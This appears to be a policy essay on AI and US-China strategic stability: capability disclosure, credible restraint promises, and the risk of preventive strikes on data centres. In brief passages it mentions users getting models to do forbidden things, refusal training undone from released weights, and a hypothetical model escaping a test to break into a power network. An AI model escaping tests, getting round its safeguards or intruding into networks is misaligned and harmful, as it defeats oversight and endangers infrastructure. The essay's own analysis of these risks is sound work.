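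Disclosing in steps limits how much a state can lose if its rival cheats. If B would lose 0.2 by disclosing everything and getting nothing back from A, ten equal steps limit the loss to 0.02 at a time. At the last step, however, A no longer needs B's goodwill and may keep its final secret. B can foresee this and stop earlier. This problem may be smaller for AI, because new models keep appearing and so no exchange has to be the last. But some secrets cannot be divided into small parts, and a rival that has seen only half the evidence may misread it or attack before it sees the rest. Disclosing everything at once avoids the delay, but a state cannot take the information back if its rival exploits it.

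Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* treats how and when to reveal a capability as decisions in their own right, and compares American choices about the B-1 and B-2 bombers and the F-117 stealth aircraft. Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* gives three reasons a state might reveal a secret capability during a crisis: to substitute for military action, to reduce the risk in a contest of brinkmanship, or to compensate for weakness on the battlefield. A rival aware of the third reason may take a sudden demonstration of AI as a sign that the state's other forces are in trouble. Revealing the capability outside a crisis avoids this inference but gives the rival more time to find a countermeasure.

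### Disclosure on condition that the rival does not exploit it

DiGiovanni and Clifton ask whether a state could disclose its strength only to a rival that had bound itself not to misuse the information. In their example, a country has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who assess its army will also learn where it is.

Suppose a strong B could get 0.6 by proving its strength and 0.5 by fighting. If A attacked B's weak point, A would gain 0.15 and B would lose 0.2, but if A attacked the wrong place, A would lose 0.2. A does better not to attack if it has to guess where the weak point is. Once its inspectors have found the weak point, A attacks, and B ends up with 0.4, less than it would get by fighting. B therefore refuses inspection and fights, although both sides would prefer an inspection that A did not exploit.

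In the model, each side hands its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other side's device. B's program reveals B's strength only if A's program will leave the weak point alone and accept the agreed division. Otherwise it reveals nothing and takes the action that hurts A most. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure if the other side punished it. This includes every outcome that wastes nothing, so B can receive its 0.6 without a war. Fey and Ramsay's limits on peaceful bargaining do not apply here because those limits require that states can lie about their strength, and these programs can only reveal it truthfully or withhold it.

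Two such programs could wait for each other forever. To prevent this, each one usually simulates the other but, with a small probability, cooperates without checking. A shared random signal makes them do so at the same moment. A cheat can exploit this unchecked cooperation, but if the probability is 1 percent, cheating can gain at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

A state that shared its program might also give away the secrets stored in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both programs in a sealed computer, where they could inspect each other and report only what each had agreed to reveal. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the computer would erase its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current human institution or AI system has both the transparency and the ability to commit that their model requires.

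This design removes the fear of exploitation that stops B from offering proof, but it adds the danger that B will trust a program that does not control A's armed forces. Officials who have learned where a weak point is cannot forget it, and a later government could switch the program off. A simpler version would be safer. If the sealed computer reported to A only that B was strong, A would not learn of a weak point to exploit, and B would not need A's promise not to exploit one.

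The model also assumes that governments can make binding commitments. If they could, a state with a growing lead could guarantee its rival a share of the future prize, and proof that the lead was growing would give the rival no reason to attack.

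## Whether a leader can promise not to exploit its lead

In the two-day example, the leader's lead was growing, and the rival attacked because war was worth 1.2 to it, while peace was worth only 1.0 even if it received all of today's prize. A guaranteed 0.2 of tomorrow's prize would have closed that gap. But by tomorrow the rival would be too weak to fight for its 0.2, so the leader would hand over that share only if it would lose at least as much by breaking its promise.

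In general, if V is what a leader gains by breaking a promise and m is the penalty for breaking it, the leader keeps the promise only if:

m ≥ V

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could meet this condition if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They define restraint as deciding not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI made that easy. They recommend that the United States consider restraint out of self-interest, because a preventive war with a near-equal power would do it great harm even if it won.

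This promise covers less than the one in the example. There, a leader that promised only to let its rival survive could still keep all of tomorrow's prize, so the rival would still attack. Promising survival addresses the fear most likely to make a government risk nuclear war, but it leaves the leader free to press for concessions.

### Why a promise made today may not hold

In Patell and Guest's model, a leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader can first signal restraint, and the rival then attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. A restrained leader would gain nothing from exploiting it.

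Suppose that war now would cost each side 2, and that exploiting the lead would gain an aggressive leader 5 and cost its rival 10. A penalty of 1 for breaking the promise would not stop that leader. The same penalty might have been enough a few years earlier, when breaking the promise would have gained the leader only 0.5.

Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. The penalty for breaking the promise may also weaken while the gain from breaking it grows. If AI makes the leader enormously richer, a fine that would hurt it badly today may hardly matter.

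The other obstacle is called the type-shift problem. Standard models of signalling assume that a state's aims never change, but governments lose elections and leaders change their minds. Nobody has ever held the power that a decisive advantage would bring, so a rival cannot use past behaviour to judge how American officials would act if they had it.

A rival that is sure the leader is benign today will still attack if it thinks the leader is too likely to become aggressive. In the model, the highest risk the rival will accept is its loss from war divided by its loss from being exploited, which here is 2/10, or 20 percent. If each election had a 10 percent chance of bringing an aggressive government to power, the risk would be 19 percent over two elections and 27 percent over three. The rival would therefore wait if it expected the leader to gain its advantage after two elections, but attack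 if it expected that to take three.

A penalty of at least 5 would solve both problems, because it would restrain an aggressive leader as well as a benign one. It would fail only if a later leader valued domination at more than 5.

### Signals that cost something

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) classifies signals by whether the sender incurs the cost now or later and whether that cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Patell and Guest apply this scheme to restraint.

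A government ties its hands by exposing itself to a penalty if it breaks its word. An American president might publicly promise to use advanced AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, so that voters and foreign governments could punish a breach. Both obstacles weaken this signal. Foreign governments can punish a state only while they have some leverage over it, and a new president may care less about the country's reputation. American voters might also forgive a broken promise to an adversary if they thought the country had gained from it. Patell and Guest expect some penalty to remain, because Americans might find ruling the world by force less appealing than simply outgrowing every other country, but they doubt the penalty would be enough.

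Congress could increase the penalty by requiring the president to consult it before a first strike, but the law would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or seemed likely to last, more than a week. A strike by AI-run weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Current rules on covert action also let a president keep most of Congress uninformed.

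Sunk costs are payments that the leader makes up front and never recovers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of large investments in facilities for testing AI. Such a payment is normally convincing because a bluffer would not make it, but when the leader expects a decisive advantage, an insincere leader is willing to pay more than a sincere one. In the numerical example, a restrained leader would pay up to 2 to avoid a war in which it would lose 2. An aggressive leader would pay up to 7, because avoiding war would also let it gain 5 later. The rival therefore learns nothing from the payment, and money already spent does not restrain the leader after its power grows or its government changes.

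Real officials may not reason this way. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament and found that both tied hands and sunk costs affected how they judged a state's resolve. Resolve is a willingness to fight, so we can't infer from this result whether sunk costs would also reassure a rival. If sunk costs did reassure, they might prevent a war, but an aggressive leader could use them to buy time.

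The leader pays instalment costs later, whatever it does in the meantime. Quek's example is the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's country. For AI, the leader could fund research every year on making models obey rules. An aggressive leader would pay for this too, for the same reason it would pay a sunk cost, so instalments overcome neither obstacle. The spending is also weak evidence of good intentions because developers and governments want obedient models for their own purposes.

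Reducible costs are payments that the leader makes in advance and recovers by keeping its promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy the chips. This penalty would not depend on voters or on the goodwill of other states, so it might survive a change of government better than a public pledge. The power-shift problem remains, because the chips must still be worth at least as much to the leader as what it would gain by breaking the promise.

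In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a signal more credible even when they were small, while the other kinds of cost did so only when they were large. Small deposits might therefore reassure foreign officials. But the inequality above implies that they would not stop an aggressive leader, so the reassurance could be false.

Patell and Guest point out further difficulties with such deposits. If the United States got its property back on a fixed date, it could wait and attack the next day, so they prefer chips that could stay abroad indefinitely. A powerful enough state might also take its deposit back by force, although it would then have to strike the holder and the rival at the same time. They also suggest depositing prized historical artefacts, which would stay scarce however rich AI made the country.

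Chips have another advantage over money if the leader needs them to exploit its lead. Suppose the deposited chips are worth 3 to the leader, and losing them would cut its gain from exploitation from 5 to 2.5. The penalty of 3 would then exceed the gain of 2.5, even though the chips are worth less than the original gain of 5. But the country holding the chips would have great power over the United States, and might seize them even if the United States had done nothing wrong.

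These penalties usually work by restraining an aggressive leader rather than exposing it, because restrained and aggressive leaders will both accept the terms to avoid an attack. Patell and Guest found an exception when an aggressive leader prefers war now to an advantage it could never use, perhaps because it fears that its rival will catch up. If the penalty is also large enough, such a leader will refuse the terms, which reveals its intentions.

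### Making exploitation impossible

A leader could try to remove its ability to exploit its lead, instead of penalising itself for doing so. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. For example, American developers could build AI models that always refuse to help undermine another country's sovereignty. If this worked, the guarantee would hold even if American power grew or the president changed.

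Developers cannot yet build such models reliably. Users often get models to do things the developer has forbidden, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse. A rival would have to check that every known model had the guarantee and kept it, and that the United States had no secret models without it. Inspections that thorough could reveal the methods that gave the United States its lead.

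The guarantee would also have to cover what the models helped create. A model might make a harmless-looking scientific discovery that engineers later turned into a weapon, or help build a successor that lacked the guarantee. Developers could train each model to refuse to build such a successor, but if nobody could change that rule, any mistake in it would be permanent.

Rivals may also doubt that a government will accept limits on its own AI. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* discusses a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense that raised the question of who decides whether the armed forces may use language models in lethal autonomous weapons. The department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction on 26 March 2026. If a company's rules bind the government only until the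 government objects, they will do little to reassure Beijing. Chinese military researchers already treat American AI companies as an extension of the state, according to research that Patell and Guest cite.

Limits on weapons might be easier to check than limits on AI models. Patell and Guest consider "active shields", weapons that would fire only in response to an attack. A computer inside the weapon would have to determine whether an attack had happened, and either side might try to deceive it. A missile that disabled itself over a rival's territory would only have to detect its own location. Even then, the rival would need to know that such limits covered most of the American arsenal and that the United States was not building replacements without them.

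Patell and Guest also propose a switch that would cut power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. This would be an automatic penalty, somewhat like the clause in the 2015 nuclear agreement that restored UN sanctions on Iran unless the Security Council voted otherwise. A rival might trigger the switch by faking evidence of a strike. They accept that governments are very unlikely to agree to such devices today, and do not claim that governments should.

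### How much reassurance a rival needs

Most of these difficulties are worst when the rival is certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and would abuse it. Patell and Guest's main qualification is that a real rival will probably be unsure of both, and of whether such an advantage is possible. That uncertainty leaves less fear for the promise to remove. If the rival expects to catch up eventually, the promise also needs to last only until then.

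In the example, the rival attacks if it thinks the chance of being exploited is above 20 percent. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that the leader would reach it if it is possible, and a 50 percent chance that the leader would then exploit it. Multiplying these gives 15 percent, so the rival waits even if the leader promises nothing.

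Now suppose the leader publishes evidence that convinces the rival that the leader will reach any advantage that is possible. The risk rises to 25 percent, and the rival attacks. If a promise had already lowered the chance of exploitation from 50 to 30 percent, the risk would be only 15 percent, and the rival would wait. The promise therefore prevents a war only once the leader has disclosed the evidence, since the rival would not have attacked before then anyway.

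Each demonstration of capability can make a promise that used to be good enough inadequate. If a demonstration of AI that could find hidden submarines raised the chance that a decisive advantage is possible from 50 to 90 percent, the risk would be 27 percent even with the promise. To prevent an attack, the leader would have to reduce the chance of exploitation to about 22 percent.

By this reasoning, a government that plans to reveal a growing lead should bind itself first, but doing so may alert its rivals. Patell and Guest suggest that the Pentagon could give Congress more oversight of secret programmes that develop AI-designed weapons, and they warn that rivals might infer that such weapons were coming. They think the benefit probably outweighs this risk, because new oversight rules are only weak evidence of a decisive advantage. Even so, the rules might lead a rival to start worrying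 about such an advantage.

The figures also hold only if an attack is certain to end the danger. If it had an even chance of success, the rival would not attack until the risk of exploitation exceeded 40 percent, because half the time it would suffer the losses of a war and remain exposed.

A leader that finds a way to make binding promises may face new demands. Once rivals knew that the United States could make a believable promise about its AI, they might use threats to extract promises from it that went well beyond respect for their sovereignty. Patell and Guest leave open how a leader could limit its commitments to reasonable ones.

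### Whether rivals could trust the leader at all

Hendrycks and Khoja think that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence. They write that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances to use it only for peaceful purposes. They would rely instead on the threat of sabotage under mutual assured AI malfunction. Patell and Guest object that this leaves out the possibility of building trust deliberately.

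The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Patell and Guest agree that their measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was certain of both American dominance and hostility. Hendrycks and Khoja expect rivals to become nearly certain of a state's dominance once it automates AI research. If superintelligence followed within months, a rival would have little time to learn whether a promise was sincere. The case for restraint is stronger while the leader's eventual advantage is still in doubt.

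Sabotage does not remove the need for trust either. A state that halts its project under threat must trust its rivals to leave it alone afterwards and not to continue their own projects in secret. As Patell and Guest note, following Schelling, a threat deters only if the threatened state expects better treatment for complying. These promises should be easier to keep, however, because the states making them could still punish one another.

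### Relying less on promises

Mazarr thinks the United States and China could not solve the problem just by pledging not to attack each other's AI, because they trust each other too little. He sees these pledges as a basis for further steps, such as cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons. He also wants the United States to show restraint in how it uses each new AI capability.

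Mazarr expects gradual progress, which would make promises easier to keep. Suppose the leader could gain 5 from exploitation all at once, or 0.5 at each of ten steps, and the penalty for a breach is always 1. It would break its promise in the first case, but not at any single step in the second. A patient aggressive leader could still behave well for nine steps and then use everything it had accumulated, so gradual progress helps only if the rival keeps up enough to prevent that accumulation. Mazarr also wants the United States to keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind. If China did the same, it might be that neither country would gain a lead large enough to make breaking a promise worthwhile.

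Resilience can reduce a rival's fear even if the leader promises nothing. If the rival protected itself so that its loss from exploitation fell from 10 to 5, it would accept a 40 percent risk of exploitation instead of 20 percent. This protection would remain after a change of government in the United States.

Frelinger and Mueller, however, write about resilience for the United States. Their "AGI Rideout" strategy, which aims neither to win the race nor to slow it, adds ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. This might convince a rival that an attack would fail, but it would not make the rival less afraid of what the United States might do later. To reduce that fear, Washington would have to tolerate similar protection in China, and perhaps help with it. Frelinger and Mueller also want American leaders to keep as many long-term options as possible, but a promise of restraint is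 believable only if it makes one of those options impossible or too damaging to use.

A leader could also give up its lead instead of promising not to exploit it. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, recommends a scenario in which countries delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the best. Countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". Rivals would not have to trust the former leader, because it could not take back what it had published. But the former leader would have no lead to protect it if a rival later broke the agreement in secret.

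## Whether governments believe a decisive AI lead is coming

A government that expects to catch up with its rival has little reason to attack or to seek a promise of restraint. Those options matter only if its leaders believe the rival could soon gain a decisive strategic advantage. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs matter more here than whether those beliefs are correct. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Presidents Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 but did not go into what the word meant.

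### American statements and actions

The term "super intelligence" reveals little about American beliefs, because the Trump administration now uses it, or "SI", for AI of any kind. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump disliked the name "artificial intelligence". In September, the menu above the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) listed "Lead the World in AI" as the first of its top priorities. The same link read "Lead the World in SI" above *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026), which the White House published in November. A Chinese analyst could mistake this change of label for a new plan to build superintelligence.

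Leading the world in AI is therefore official policy, but Trump does not describe AI as dangerous. On 21 September he mocked warnings of an AI catastrophe and promised to speed up, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026). TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026) reported that he also called concerns about AI safety a "hoax" and said the only guardrail needed was a president with a high IQ.

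These remarks are about AI turning against people, so they don't show that Trump would be unconcerned about a Chinese lead. If anything, a leader who thinks AI is powerful and easy to control has more reason to want a lead than one who expects to lose control.

The US government's actions suggest that it thinks the AI gap with China matters. In July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that the administration had pressed Anthropic to disable two of its best models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened limits on advanced AI chip exports (BigGo Finance). A government that expected a decisive lead would take these steps, but so would one that worried only about hackers and better Chinese weapons.

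### Chinese statements

Chinese leaders have talked mainly about keeping AI under control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi used the phrase "under human control" at the White House on 24 September, while Trump resisted new curbs. In its account of the Shenzhen talks, China repeated that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

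In November 2026, an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, used much stronger language. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. An essay in Qiushi does not set policy, but the journal would be very unlikely to print such a warning if the party's leaders thought it absurd.

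Fear of losing control of AI affects the risk of war differently from fear of a rival's lead. If both governments have this fear, each would welcome a slowdown by the other and has some reason to slow down itself. If only the weaker one has it, the leader can't offer anything to remove it. In the earlier example, the rival attacked if it put the risk of being exploited above 20 percent, and a promise of restraint lowered that risk to 15 percent. Suppose the rival also sees a 10 percent chance that the leader will lose control of its AI, which would harm the rival as badly as being exploited. The combined risk is 23.5 percent, so the rival attacks even though it believes the promise.

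To calm such a rival, the leading state would have to show both that its AI was safe and that its intentions were good. Trump's public dismissal of the danger undermines that reassurance because it suggests to Beijing that nobody in the White House is watching for it.

### Whether China is trying to be first

Mueller suggested that China's leaders might be content to follow quickly and put American inventions to better use. The closest support comes from Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (Center for a New American Security, 2026). Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI developers the way it guides those in Silicon Valley, and may never do so. He calls China's approach a messy and still-developing mix.

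Chinese diplomacy also emphasises the spread of AI. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source models. Heads of American AI companies have written essays predicting where the technology is going and what could go wrong. The technology commentator Michael Parekh looked for Chinese counterparts and concluded that Chinese developers do not write them and concentrate on releasing products (*The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, 2026).

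None of this proves that China has chosen to stay behind the United States in AI. A country short of advanced chips would trail whatever its leaders wanted, and a secret race for AGI might look much the same from outside. The evidence of a choice would be stronger if China had plenty of chips and still used them for everyday services rather than ever larger training runs.

A strategy of following also keeps the peace only while the follower thinks it can catch up. If American companies automated AI research and guarded the results well, Beijing might decide that it would soon have nothing left to copy. Proof that the American lead was growing could therefore lead Beijing to abandon the strategy and become less willing to tolerate the lead.

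For now, many Chinese commentators seem confident. Asia Times reports that state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that China was gaining the advantage. They expected tighter American controls, but thought these would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. This confidence makes a preventive attack by China less likely, though it could lead Beijing to misread an offer of information as a sign of weakness.

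### What the dialogue and incident channel are meant to carry

When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). By July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was due to lead the talks for the United States. The consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to agree on basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner). Roytburg reported that the two governments had held their first session by 24 September.

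At the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two sides used different names for the technology. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the leaders had agreed to call it super intelligence. The White House did so, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) refers only to artificial intelligence.

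Both governments described the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Neither promised to share information about how capable its models are, how much computing power it has or how fast its AI is improving. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments". The dialogue could still make later disclosure easier by settling definitions, because governments cannot usefully tell each other how many frontier models they have until they agree on what a frontier model is.

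The incident channel has a narrower purpose. If a Chinese model escaped from a test and broke into an American power company's network, Washington might mistake the break-in for the start of a war. Beijing could use the channel to explain promptly that nobody had ordered it.

But a government that had ordered the intrusion would make the same call. This is the cheap talk problem again, so the call would need to come with evidence, such as records of what the model did and when its operators noticed. An honest report would also reveal that China had a model able to break into such a network, perhaps a model that American intelligence had not known about. A government hiding its best AI would therefore be tempted to say nothing and hope that nobody traced the intrusion. The channel will work best for incidents involving models that both sides already know about.

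The September summit also sped up work on military crisis communications. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the new working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating, though the summit brought no major breakthrough. Communication links would help if A learned during a crisis that it had offered too little and needed to offer more, but they would not make a promise about the future easier to believe.

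Thorbecke reports that after the Shenzhen talks in November, Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

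If both armed forces kept to the agreement, human control would reduce the danger of the "flash war" that Brundage described. But a rival cannot see whether a person weighed the decision to strike or simply approved a machine's recommendation. Neither side learns from the agreement who is ahead in AI, and both remain free to pursue the kind of lead that might provoke a preventive attack.

### A proposal to prepare for strikes

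Neither the United States nor China has publicly threatened to attack the other's AI projects. Stokes, who does not speak for the American government, wants Washington to prepare for the possibility. In a report that CNAS published on 27 August 2026, he assumes that AGI is near or already exists and examines how the two countries might then behave. He does not predict when AGI will arrive.

Stokes's proposal applies if a surprise breakthrough brings China close to AGI before the United States, or lets China reach it first. He thinks Washington should then consider extreme measures, including military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, possibly before China has AGI. Officials would first have to decide which buildings to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. According to a news article quoted by the forum user Hotznplotzn, Stokes acknowledged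 that bombing "would cross a major threshold" in relations between the two countries.

Stokes also proposes less violent options. The United States could steal or reverse-engineer Chinese AGI, although he says that for decades its intelligence agencies have not been organised to gather technological secrets. CNAS recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, and better tracking of what goes into frontier models and what they can do. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China to discuss AGI.

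Stokes's own analysis weakens the case for strikes. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and might fail. If that process is slow, the United States would have time to catch up, and bombing a nuclear-armed country would not be worth the risk. He also accepts that AGI may arrive gradually or unnoticed, in which case officials would not know whether his condition had been met.

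He has urged the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to work out what intelligence would justify such action. That standard would be hard to meet. Suppose American officials think there is a 5 percent chance that China is about to reach AGI first, and that their agencies would raise the alarm 80 percent of the time if this were true and 10 percent of the time if it were false. After an alarm, the probability would still be only about 30 percent, so about seven in ten strikes ordered on this evidence would hit a programme that was not about to succeed.

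William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking data centres over how China might later use them would be "the height of recklessness". He warned that such a strike could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers.

Under the proposal, a Chinese company that exaggerated its progress to attract investors could contribute to American alarm. An accurate Chinese disclosure would prevent an American strike if China was far from AGI, but would provide the missing justification for one if China was close.

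### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

Governments already treat data centres as military targets. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran attacked Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

Rivalry over AI probably did not motivate the attacks. The war had started over Iran's nuclear programme and other disputes, Iran was not competing to build the most advanced AI, and damage to cloud services in the Gulf would have done little to slow research in American laboratories. The buildings belonged to a large American company and were within Iran's reach. The war was already under way, so the attacks were not preventive in Mueller's sense.

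Iran's strikes show that a state can hit commercial data centres with ordinary weapons, and that owners cannot count on civilian use to protect them. They are much weaker evidence of whether China or the United States would attack the other's data centres. Iran was already fighting the United States and had little left to lose by widening its targets, whereas China or the United States would be starting a war.

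### War games

Since no state has faced a rival on the verge of AGI, researchers have asked people to act out similar crises. In autumn 2025, a journalist played a senior Chinese general in a war game run by Stanford's Hoover Institution. According to the journalist's account, *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), the Chinese team tried to be cautious. A few days later in the scenario, an AI-enabled system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing some of those aboard.

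The players then learned that American ships were patrolling with Taiwan's navy. Their intelligence sources told them that the American president was close to announcing an alliance with Taiwan and basing troops there. An accident had brought the two sides to the edge of war without either gaining a lead in AI.

The organisers scripted the accident, so the game can't show how often such accidents would happen. It can only show how players respond, and a journalist playing a Chinese general may respond quite differently from a real general. The Hoover Institution also held a panel in October 2025 on how AI might steady or escalate a crisis between the two countries.

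The RAND exercises described by Predd and colleagues come closer to the question of preventive attack, because participants had to advise the American government on AGI. Their advice depended on whether they expected a first-mover advantage and how much time they thought was left. Their estimates of the time left depended on what they meant by AGI. Two officials who had read the same intelligence could therefore disagree about whether to act because one pictured a capable office assistant and the other a machine that could design weapons by itself. This makes it more worrying that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it.

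Even realistic games would have to be repeated a great many times to establish how likely a war is. If the true chance of war in each game were 26 percent, ten independent games would still all end peacefully about one time in twenty. Most organisers run far too few games to rule out a chance of war that any government would find alarming.

Wargames can better test the effect of a single belief. Organisers could give every team the same crisis, tell half of them that experts expect the first country with AGI to keep its lead for good, and tell the others that experts expect rivals to catch up within a year. If the first group attacked much more often, the difference would come from what the organisers told them. A third group could learn that the experts disagree, which is closer to the advice real leaders receive.

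### Whether to tell leaders how powerful AI may become

Such a result would worsen the dilemma that Import AI drew from RAND's work on preventive attack. If advisers convince leaders that AI will be immensely powerful, the leaders may decide to attack. The advisers could instead say little and hope that powerful AI will bring stability once it arrives.

Staying silent about AGI also carries risks. A leader who first hears about it during a crisis will have little time to question the claim, and Kreps thinks states are most likely to miscalculate during a long period of uncertainty. It may also be too late to stay silent, because the heads of American AI companies have been publishing their predictions since 2024. Parekh thinks their essays are already shaping American policy. He also thinks China's leaders take note of them, so arguments that persuade the American government may also persuade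 China's.

Whether leaders attack after learning how powerful AI may become depends largely on what else they learn. The rival in the earlier example attacks if it thinks an attack is certain to work and puts the risk of being exploited above 20 percent. If its leader puts that risk at 10 percent, and an adviser's explanation of how powerful AI may become raises the estimate to 30 percent, the leader orders an attack. If the adviser had also explained that an attack had only an even chance of ending the danger, the threshold would have been 40 percent and the leader would have held back.

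A warning about AI's power is most dangerous when it comes without an equally careful account of what an attack could achieve. Advisers can also explain that AI may become very powerful without giving the first country to build it a lasting lead, a distinction that enthusiasts often miss. Expecting a lasting lead does more to make an attack attractive than expecting AI to be powerful.

The people best placed to explain this may have reasons not to. Companies gain from exaggeration, and so do officials who want a larger budget. A leader who hears mainly from them will get only the first half of the adviser's briefing.

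Publishing advice can also make a rival's actions harder to interpret. Chinese planners can read Stokes's proposals as easily as American ones can, and might respond by moving important data centres underground. American analysts would then have to decide whether China was protecting itself from the strikes Stokes described or hiding a system close to AGI.
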